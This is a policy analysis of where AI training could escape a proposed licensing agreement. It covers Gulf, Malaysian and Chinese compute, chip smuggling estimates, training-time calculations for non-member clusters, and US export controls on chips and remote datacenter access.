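The UAE's government hopes AI will replace some of its oil income. In return for chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American datacenters, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. It has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. The Emirati investor MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing joining OpenAI's next funding round, of $20 billion to $30 billion.

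### The strikes on Amazon's datacenters

War broke out in February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Drones hit both Emirati sites directly, causing structural damage and cutting power. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the Bahrain site had helped provide intelligence to the American military.

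AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate buildings and power, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. The strikes damaged two zones in the UAE. In September AWS said it could not restore access to data and resources that customers had kept only in one of them, EnterpriseAM reports, and its services in the region were still disrupted that month. Khazna says its own datacenters kept running throughout, although it has an interest in saying so.

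Training is less vulnerable to this kind of loss than a bank's records are. Developers save copies of an unfinished model at intervals, and a developer that sends them abroad can resume training on other chips after losing a building. But it cannot quickly replace the cluster, so developers that train in a state under threat can't be sure when they will finish, even if their models survive.

In April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, near an air base that houses American troops. By September, officials were reworking the 5-gigawatt plan, according to six people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The first gigawatt would go ahead with added protection, while the rest would probably be spread across the country. Options included air defenses, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work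 was progressing as planned.

Dispersal would make the UAE less suitable for the largest runs, because every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and a run spread over distant sites is slower. Dispersal would hardly hinder a run just above the MIRI draft's limit, which needs only one small datacenter. It would also give inspectors more buildings to visit, some underground.

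### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has announced plans as large as the UAE's, but its known projects are at an earlier stage. Humain aims for more than 6 gigawatts of datacenters by 2034. In October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia for an 84-megawatt project, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. That is enough power for about 42,000 GB300s, slightly more than the American approval of 2025 allows. Under an earlier plan, Humain's first order from Nvidia was for 18,000 GB300s to start a 500-megawatt cluster. Those chips would use only 36 megawatts, or 7% of the cluster's capacity.

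The best-known project is a 500-megawatt datacenter for Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Observer, an American news outlet, described it in November 2025 as xAI's first hub outside the United States. At full size, it could power about 250,000 GB300s, seven times Humain's approved total. An assessor should list it as announced until there is evidence of construction, power supply and chip deliveries.

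Humain's partners have different amounts of control over its datacenters. AWS is to run the cloud systems in an "AI Zone", on which it and Humain plan to spend more than $5 billion. Humain is to operate the datacenters that it fills with Nvidia chips, which Saudi officials describe as a national asset for training the country's own models. If Humain used those datacenters to train a model that the agreement's members had forbidden, there would be no American operator to refuse. At the xAI site, the customer would be an American developer, which the US government could pressure at home.

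Washington can withdraw Saudi Arabia's access to chips more easily than the UAE's. Humain buys chips under a license that the United States can revoke for one product or user, while the UAE's position is written into the export regulations. Park told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi license "may be ephemeral". She attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defense ties with the United States and partly to enforcement, since BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

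Both countries have links to China that worry members of Congress. The Chinese company Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, although Humain has promised not to buy its equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. In exchange for American technology, the Saudi crown prince, who chairs Humain, has raised his planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. He wants AI to help end the Saudi economy's dependence on oil, and Humain's stated goal is to handle 7% of the world's AI work by 2030.

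### Qatar

Qatar is one of the world's largest exporters of natural gas and had less AI infrastructure than its neighbors until recently. If buyers take all the chips approved in November 2026, those chips will need about 600 megawatts. An assessor should look for power plants, grid connections and finished buildings on that scale, because chips without them would sit in storage.

The division of ownership is the most useful fact about the Qatari deal, because an American company that ran a forbidden model on its own chips in Qatar would put its business at home at risk, while QAI would not face that risk. QAI's share is about 100,000 chips, almost three times what the United States approved for either G42 or Humain in 2025. That share alone would make Qatar an important host if it stayed outside an agreement. However, the approval was less than a month old in December and does not show that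 any chips were delivered.

Qatar's government, like Abu Dhabi's, also invests in AI developers. Its sovereign wealth fund, the QIA, is a known backer of Anthropic. A host that owns shares in American AI companies has a financial reason to keep their training lawful, but also a reason to offer them datacenter space if the US government tells them to stop training.

### Malaysia, Norway and Kazakhstan

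Malaysia differs from the Gulf states because foreign customers already use its datacenters to train models. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that Chinese companies have trained on rented chips there and in Thailand. According to *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, the United States rejected applications by ByteDance and Alibaba for over 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Even if each chip needed only the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 does, together they would have drawn about 1.5 gigawatts, compared with about 3.5 gigawatts projected for all of Malaysia's datacenters in 2027.

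Both governments have since tightened their rules. The American export rule of November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said that datacenters will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would include much of what a facility license requires, but they would not show what each customer is training, which is harder to learn in a country where many customers rent from commercial operators.

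Norway is a good place to build a datacenter because it has cheap hydropower, a cool climate and reliable courts, and American exporters treat it as a close partner. It also adopts most of the European Union's market rules. If Washington and Brussels backed a licensing agreement, Norway would probably join, which makes it a poor haven for unlicensed training.

Kazakhstan is more likely to stay outside an agreement led by Western countries, but it could host less computing. Its coal power is cheap, but supply ran short after bitcoin miners arrived. American exporters need a license to ship AI chips there, and none of the six cloud companies in the 2023 census had a cloud region in the country. It might still host a small cluster, particularly one with Chinese chips.

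### Data embassies

In all of these countries, the host's law ordinarily governs a datacenter on its territory. Under an exception called a *data embassy*, the host agrees that the law of another state, the guest, will govern all or part of a datacenter.

Estonia has had a data embassy since 2019. It keeps copies of its main government databases in a datacenter in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. If an attack destroyed the originals, the Estonian state could continue to work from the copies. Gulf states became more interested in data embassies after the strikes on AWS. A global cloud company can move its customers to another country when it loses a building, but a government that runs its own servers may have no other place to run its systems. No Gulf state had a data embassy abroad by late October, according to EnterpriseAM. Jesse Marks, a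 consultant, told EnterpriseAM that host countries hesitate to accept sensitive work on their territory that they cannot see.

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would let a foreign government run a datacenter in the kingdom under its own law, by agreement with the Saudi government. It would also let commercial datacenters keep their customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state. A draft law grants no immunity, so an assessor must first check whether the kingdom has enacted it and signed an agreement with any foreign government.

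A data embassy could shelter unlicensed training inside a member state. Suppose Saudi Arabia joined an agreement but had already let a non-member run a datacenter on Saudi territory under the non-member's law. The non-member could install 1,000 H100s there and begin a forbidden run. When inspectors asked to enter, the Saudi government would answer that it had given up the right to let them in. It could also argue that it had no duty to declare the cluster, because the cluster was outside its jurisdiction. The drafters could prevent this by applying members' duties to every chip on their territory and forbidding members to grant immunity to any cluster above the size limit.

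The same arrangement could also extend licensing to a non-member state. If the UAE stayed out while the United States joined, the two could agree that American law governs training on one campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would then need a facility license and its customers would need run approvals, even though the UAE had accepted no limits elsewhere. Developers who wanted to keep selling in member states would have a lawful place to train in the Gulf. But the UAE would still control the roads, the police and the power supply, so inspectors could work there only as long as it let them in.

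A facility license is easier to reconcile with the secrecy that guests want than a run approval is. Inspectors can count chips and measure power without reading the data on the servers. To approve a run under the MIRI draft, they would have to see the training code and data, which data embassies exist to prevent. An agreement with a guest would need a specific exception to allow that access.

### Dependence on Washington or growing freedom

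Observers disagree about who would prevail if Washington and a Gulf host wanted different things. Some expect Washington would, because the host depends on American chips. No rival yet matches Nvidia's best products for training, and the main American alternatives need the same export approvals. Much of the software is also American, and American companies operate many of the systems. Before President Trump's second term, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, identified export controls as Washington's main means of keeping its authority over foreign datacenters. The UAE has encouraged this view. Its ambassador said in May that the country was "all in on American tech" and not hedging.

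Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty" as it becomes part of the computing network on which American companies rely. He argues that open models, cheap energy and patient capital would then leave no outside power in full control. He also thinks a complete reversal of American policy is unlikely, because American companies are locked in and would lose by it too. Soliman, who is also a director at a consulting firm, is describing a trend more than the present situation.

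Gulf investors' shareholdings are weaker evidence of freedom than their size suggests. No Gulf investor owns 5% of Anthropic, the stake at which the company would have to name it in its stock market filing. Core42 is also expanding datacenters in New York and Minneapolis, where American courts could reach them in a dispute. Political ties may give Abu Dhabi more influence. An Emirati company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase affected chip approvals. The UAE has also not cut all its ties with China. Domino Theory, a news site, notes that the Chinese air force announced in December 2025 that it would join a training exercise in the UAE, and two Emirati state funds still invest in China.

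Both readings are partly right because they concern different chips. Washington can refuse future deliveries, which would badly hurt a host that needs new chips every year to remain competitive. But G42 could keep using the chips already installed for years, far longer than a forbidden run needs. Dependence therefore strongly restrains a state that wants a lasting AI industry, but does little to stop one that has decided to complete a single run.

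It also matters who operates the cluster. An American operator can refuse a job or withdraw its staff, and the US government can punish it if it does neither. Humain's own datacenters, QAI's share of the Qatari chips and anything Emirati agencies buy for themselves lack this safeguard.

Washington has not restricted the size of training runs in the states where it has influence, and it has no domestic licensing law to extend to them. If the United States joined an agreement, it could require foreign chip buyers to get approval for training runs, in addition to the logs, audits and inspections it already asks of them. This requirement would be hardest to apply to the UAE's government agencies, because the July rule lets them import chips without an export license, leaving Washington no license to attach it to.

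## Estimating what a non-member could train

An assessor who knows roughly how many chips a non-member controls can estimate what it could train with one formula:

training time = F ÷ (N × s × u)

F is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips used, and s is each chip's rated speed in FLOP per second. The last term, u, is *utilization*, the share of the rated speed that the chips reach in practice. The worked cases use an assumed utilization of 40%.

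### From chips to FLOP

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that developers have set to zero. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the right speed is half as high, about 990 trillion. For the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, it is 2.25 quadrillion, half the listed 4.5 quadrillion. At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and a B200 about 9 × 10^14.

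The same footnote can distort comparisons between manufacturers. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and Nvidia's H200 at 4 quadrillion. The Nvidia figure appears to assume sparsity. Without sparsity, the Huawei chip has about half the H200's speed rather than a quarter.

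| Chips | Useful FLOP per second | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 6.3 × 10^15 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 750 H100s | 3 × 10^17 | 9 hours | 39 days | 53 years |
| 100,000 B200s | 9 × 10^19 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 64 days |

The first two sizes are the MIRI draft's thresholds for approval and for prohibition. The last column uses the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, falls between the prohibition threshold and Grok 4. The 750 H100s would need five months for a run of that size, and the 100,000 B200s would need half a day.

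The non-member with 100,000 B200s is hypothetical, but the number is realistic, since the United States approved about as many chips for Qatar's QAI in November. Such a state could match the largest runs of mid-2025, though probably not those of late 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that pace continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 were about seven times the size of Grok 4's, and the same cluster would need more than a year to complete one.

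Developers can also train at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization when estimating the cost of training runs. Under those assumptions, each chip does 2.5 times as much useful work as the table assumes, so 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years and 750 would reach it in 16 days. An inexperienced team might manage only 20% utilization at 16-bit precision, and would then need twice as long as the table shows.

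Memory also limits the size of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, and ordinary training uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with much more than 80 billion parameters would not fit without slower workarounds. Larger clusters have more memory but need faster networks. N should therefore include only chips that can work on the same run, and exclude those scattered across a country or busy serving customers.

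Estimates of national chip stocks combine different types of chip by converting them to *H100-equivalents*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the hypothetical cluster equals about 227,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chips already abroad

Epoch AI has estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. According to a summary of customs data on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares applied to that stock, the rest of the world had about 4 million H100-equivalents.

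A host government could not simply take over most of these. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and some of it is in their foreign datacenters. But a non-member would not need a large share. With 1% of the chips outside the United States and China, it would have 40,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in 18 hours and complete a run the size of Grok 4's in a year.

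The number of chips abroad will also grow while governments negotiate. Epoch AI reports that the computing power manufacturers sell each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and the rest of the world kept its share, then after two years of talks there would be several times as many chips outside the agreement when it took effect as there are now.

### New legal exports

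Exporting members can stop new chip shipments once an agreement is in force, but until then every approved sale adds to the stock abroad. The 35,000 GB300s that the United States approved for G42 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

China could receive far more chips. Under a January 2026 rule, the United States considers applications to sell it chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so these exports would amount to at most one million H100-equivalents. China's total stock was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

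Chips approved for export may not arrive. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, China restricted imports of it. An assessor should treat the million as an upper limit and use customs data to count the chips that have arrived.

### Diverted chips

Chips also reach buyers whom the exporting state did not authorize. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

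Epoch AI's final estimate blends two others. The first, from the export side, started with allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. The second, from the Chinese side, multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, and came to about 700,000.

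The evidence is weakest on what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. At 10%, the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%. The known cases are also few, and allegations about servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

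Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It warned that these data were patchy. It estimated from several kinds of evidence that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's calculation of Chinese resales also follows the CNAS method, so an error in that method could affect all three estimates.

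Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

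All these estimates are for China, but a small non-member could use the same kinds of brokers. According to Epoch AI, one Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Three or four ordinary orders would supply the 750 H100s in the table. They would cost about $19 million from a lawful seller, at $25,000 each. Smuggled chips may cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, or $28 million to $38 million in total. A developer barred from frontier training could probably afford that.

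### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend line is the main alternative for buyers that cannot get Nvidia chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. At the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, its output is 6% of Nvidia's.

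That total overstates how much training the chips could do. Half of the 1.5 million are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the early stage of answering a request and fitted with slower memory. At about half an H100 each, they account for roughly 375,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining chips, which are better suited to training, account for about 500,000.

Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. The fastest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is built as a stack of memory chips, and Chinese companies have only begun to produce it in quantity. Huawei has relied on smuggled memory and on foreign memory it stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei might make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

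Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Reports from late 2026 conflict on how much has changed. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips. In November, the aggregator HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* reported that DeepSeek was training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. Until developers publish details of a large training run on Ascend chips, an assessor should assume a utilization below 40% for those chips.

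Huawei has sold few chips abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian minister said the country would be the first outside China to deploy Ascend chips, but within days the government played down its role (Fortune, 2025). Huawei denied having shipped any there (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said Huawei could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a large international expansion. According to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, he also acknowledged limited supplies to some countries where demand is particularly strong.

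Remote access may spread the use of these chips faster than sales do. On 30 November 2026 Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. The announcement does not give the number or location of the chips foreigners can rent. At 40% utilization, 1,500 Ascend 950DTs could reach 10^24 FLOP within 40 days, and at 25% they would need about two months. Those 1,500 chips are one-thousandth of Huawei's output in 2026, so a shortage in China would not prevent Huawei from supplying them to a haven.

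A haven for frontier training would strain Huawei's supply much more. A host would need about 450,000 Ascend 950DTs to match 100,000 B200s, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026.

### If China is a member

The size of the largest training run possible outside the agreement depends on whether China joins. Epoch AI's central estimate is that a third of China's AI computing power was smuggled, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China stayed out and used a tenth of that for a single run, it could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 73 days. China also makes its own chips, so stopping exports would slow its supply but not end it. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. These chips are meant to run finished models, but at 40% utilization they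 could complete a run of the same size in about six months.

If China joined, the agreement would cover its existing chips, Huawei's new chips and Huawei's overseas cloud service. With both China and the United States in the agreement, members would have jurisdiction over about 82% of the world's AI computing power and control the main supplies of new chips. A frontier training run in a non-member state would depend on chips that had reached a non-member before the agreement took effect, or on a large leak of chips afterward.

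Small runs would remain difficult to prevent. China's government would have to find smuggled chips whose owners bought them through brokers and might not declare them. Dealers could also start moving chips out of the country. If 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents were moved to a compute haven, they could exceed 10^24 FLOP of training compute in four and a half days, but would need six years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

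### How a cut-off stock ages

If exporters stopped all deliveries to the hypothetical non-member with 100,000 B200s, its cluster would shrink as chips failed, even if it salvaged working parts from broken servers. If a tenth of the chips failed for good each year, about 59,000 would remain after five years. This failure rate is an assumption, and a well-run datacenter with spare parts might do better.

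Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The MIRI draft's thresholds allow for a threefold reduction each year. Progress could be much slower in a compute haven if members restrict research and the haven's own researchers have few chips for experiments, so the table compares the threefold rate with a slower rate of 1.3-fold per year.

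| Years after the cut-off | B200s still working | Time to repeat a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run | Time to match its capability, slow progress | Time to match its capability, threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 64 days | 64 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 81,000 | 79 days | 47 days | 9 days |
| 5 | 59,000 | 109 days | 29 days | 11 hours |

If a tenth of the chips fail each year, algorithms need to improve by only about 11% a year to offset the loss. If they improve faster, the cluster can train more capable models over time, even without new chips. The threefold rate may not last for five years, so the bottom right figure is an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

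Old chips become obsolete only relative to what others have. Under a licensing agreement, members would keep building larger clusters. If their frontier runs continued to grow 4.1-fold a year, a run would be 17 times larger after two years, and the surviving B200s would need more than three and a half years to complete one. Algorithmic progress would not close that gap if members had the same algorithms. Under a halt, members' runs would stop growing, and better algorithms would let the non-member's remaining chips keep gaining on the most capable models that existed when the halt began. Export controls would therefore delay a non-member for less time under a halt than under licensing, unless members also slowed the spread of better algorithms.

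### Which assumption matters most

An assessor can see where better information would help by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips lost per year, over five years | 10% and 5% | 1.3-fold |
| Precision of the arithmetic | 16-bit and 8-bit | 2-fold |
| Utilization | 20% and 50% | 2.5-fold |
| Diverted chips in China | 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 5.5-fold |
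| Algorithmic progress, over five years | 1.3-fold and 3-fold a year | 65-fold |
| Chips available for one run | 750 H100s and 100,000 B200s | 300-fold |

The number of chips in one cluster matters far more than anything else for a training run that starts soon. Over several years, algorithmic progress becomes nearly as important. It is harder to observe than chips because new methods can spread without a shipment that customs officers could record.

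The agreement's threshold determines how precise the estimate must be. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 750 H100s would exceed the limit in 78 days even at 20% utilization, so an assessor needs to know only whether a non-member can assemble several hundred advanced chips, which dozens of states probably could. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, members would have to watch only the few non-members that can acquire tens of thousands of chips and power them in one place.

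## Using chip export controls against unlicensed clusters

Members of a licensing agreement could keep clusters in non-member states small by refusing to sell chips to those states. The United States already has much of the legal authority this would take, because American companies design most AI chips and American export rules cover many chips made in foreign factories. But the US government wrote these rules mainly to keep computing power from China, and they don't depend on whether a datacenter has a facility license or a training run has approval.

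### How American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

An ordinary export control applies to goods that leave a country. An American control of this kind would miss most AI chips, because Nvidia designs its processors in the United States but TSMC makes the vast majority of them in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The *foreign direct product rule* fills this gap by extending American export rules to goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology. The rule covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, so if the United States requires a license to export them to Malaysia, anyone shipping them there from Taiwan needs one too.

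One version of the rule covers advanced computing chips worldwide. A covered chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a circuit board or server, according to the National Law Review (2026). A Mexican factory that assembles Nvidia chips into servers therefore cannot sell the servers as Mexican goods free of American restrictions.

Foreign companies mostly comply with US export controls because they need American equipment, software and customers. The United States has far less leverage over the Chinese factories that make chips for Huawei, and China's government opposes the controls.

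### From country tiers to Chinese customers

The United States began restricting advanced chip exports to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the restrictions a year later, saying it wanted to limit China's ability to modernize its military (BIS, 2023).

The *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 went much further, introducing a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could import chips with few limits, while states under a US arms embargo could import almost none. Most other countries could import roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years, or more if the buyer obtained a special authorization. At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s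 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so the cap was far too high to support a limit like the MIRI draft's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the Diffusion Rule to give buyers and countries access to large clusters if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This makes the rule the closest American precedent for making access to chips depend on good conduct, although its conditions did not require approval for training.

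Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, removing the tiers and the controls on weights but keeping the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

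### The worldwide control on datacenters

The replacement is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may revise it after comments close on 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Moonshot, a Chinese developer that the White House has said trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

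Suppose a cloud company in Chile rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer and wants to buy 2,000 more for the same datacenter. A supplier needs an export license if it knows its chips are going to a datacenter that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The Chilean company already provides nearly 16 million, so a supplier that knows this needs a license for the new order.

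Dividing the Chinese developer's chips between two sites would make no difference if the sites were *linked datacenters*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites networked to operate as a single pool. The MIRI draft takes much the same approach to distant chips that work on the same task.

Renting to an intermediary would not avoid the control either. It covers access "to or for" a Chinese company, and BIS interprets this to include a customer from elsewhere that trains advanced models for a Chinese company or provides it with such models. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content do not count toward the limit, provided that someone files a report with BIS.

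Before shipping, a supplier must find out how the Chilean datacenter checks its customers and whether anyone in China or another restricted state owns or controls those customers. If the datacenter will not provide enough information, the supplier counts as having known about the Chinese customer, according to Holland & Knight and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The National Law Review is a little milder, calling the lack of information a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

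If the Chilean company had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but signed one a year later, it would need permission from BIS before providing more than 12 million TPP of access. Whoever holds the chips at that point has this duty, even if they took no part in the original sale, and suppliers must tell their buyers about it. The control can therefore apply to chips that are already running, whereas most export rules don't affect such chips again unless somebody moves them.

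**The 90-day deadline.** Datacenters that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or face "future export restrictions". The penalty is a loss of future chips, so it will worry a cloud company that is growing more than one that already has all the chips it wants. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a datacenter that applies on time but has not received a decision by the deadline.

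BIS decides applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh. Its legal authority is also open to challenge. According to Fedasiuk, the Commerce Department considered controlling remote computing in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the power. Congress has since considered giving it that power in the Remote Access Security Act. BIS now maintains that older controls already covered datacenters where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and that companies that thought otherwise should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable". If a court rejected them, the United States could still license chip shipments but might lose its control over who rents the chips.

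### Five more countries and the chip factories

The rule also requires an export license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The United States already required licenses for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500, so the total is now about 45. For the five new countries, BIS considers American national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and how well its officials cooperate with American enforcement. The UAE has separate terms under the July 2026 rule.

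Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date. These reports would give American officials a good record of where American companies' new chips go in those five countries, but no information about what the chips compute.

The rule would also make it harder for a haven to get training chips of its own design made at an advanced factory. Foreign factories such as TSMC's now need an American license to deliver certain advanced chips to any destination, unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. Companies from Taiwan and most close partners can qualify for authorization. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot, and that they will face disruption unless they already have individual approval.

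### How host states and industry responded

Within days, Singapore and Malaysia promised to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials inspect companies there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, although he said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls. He also explained that sales figures are a poor guide to where chips are, because Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most went straight from the factory to other countries.

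Malaysia has more to lose. Datacenter and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Its second finance minister nevertheless told Bloomberg "We will comply". The damage to the country as a whole would be small. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that in the bank CIMB's worst case, where datacenters suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of construction is postponed, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. A few companies would suffer much more. Shares in two Malaysian companies that depend on datacenter construction fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

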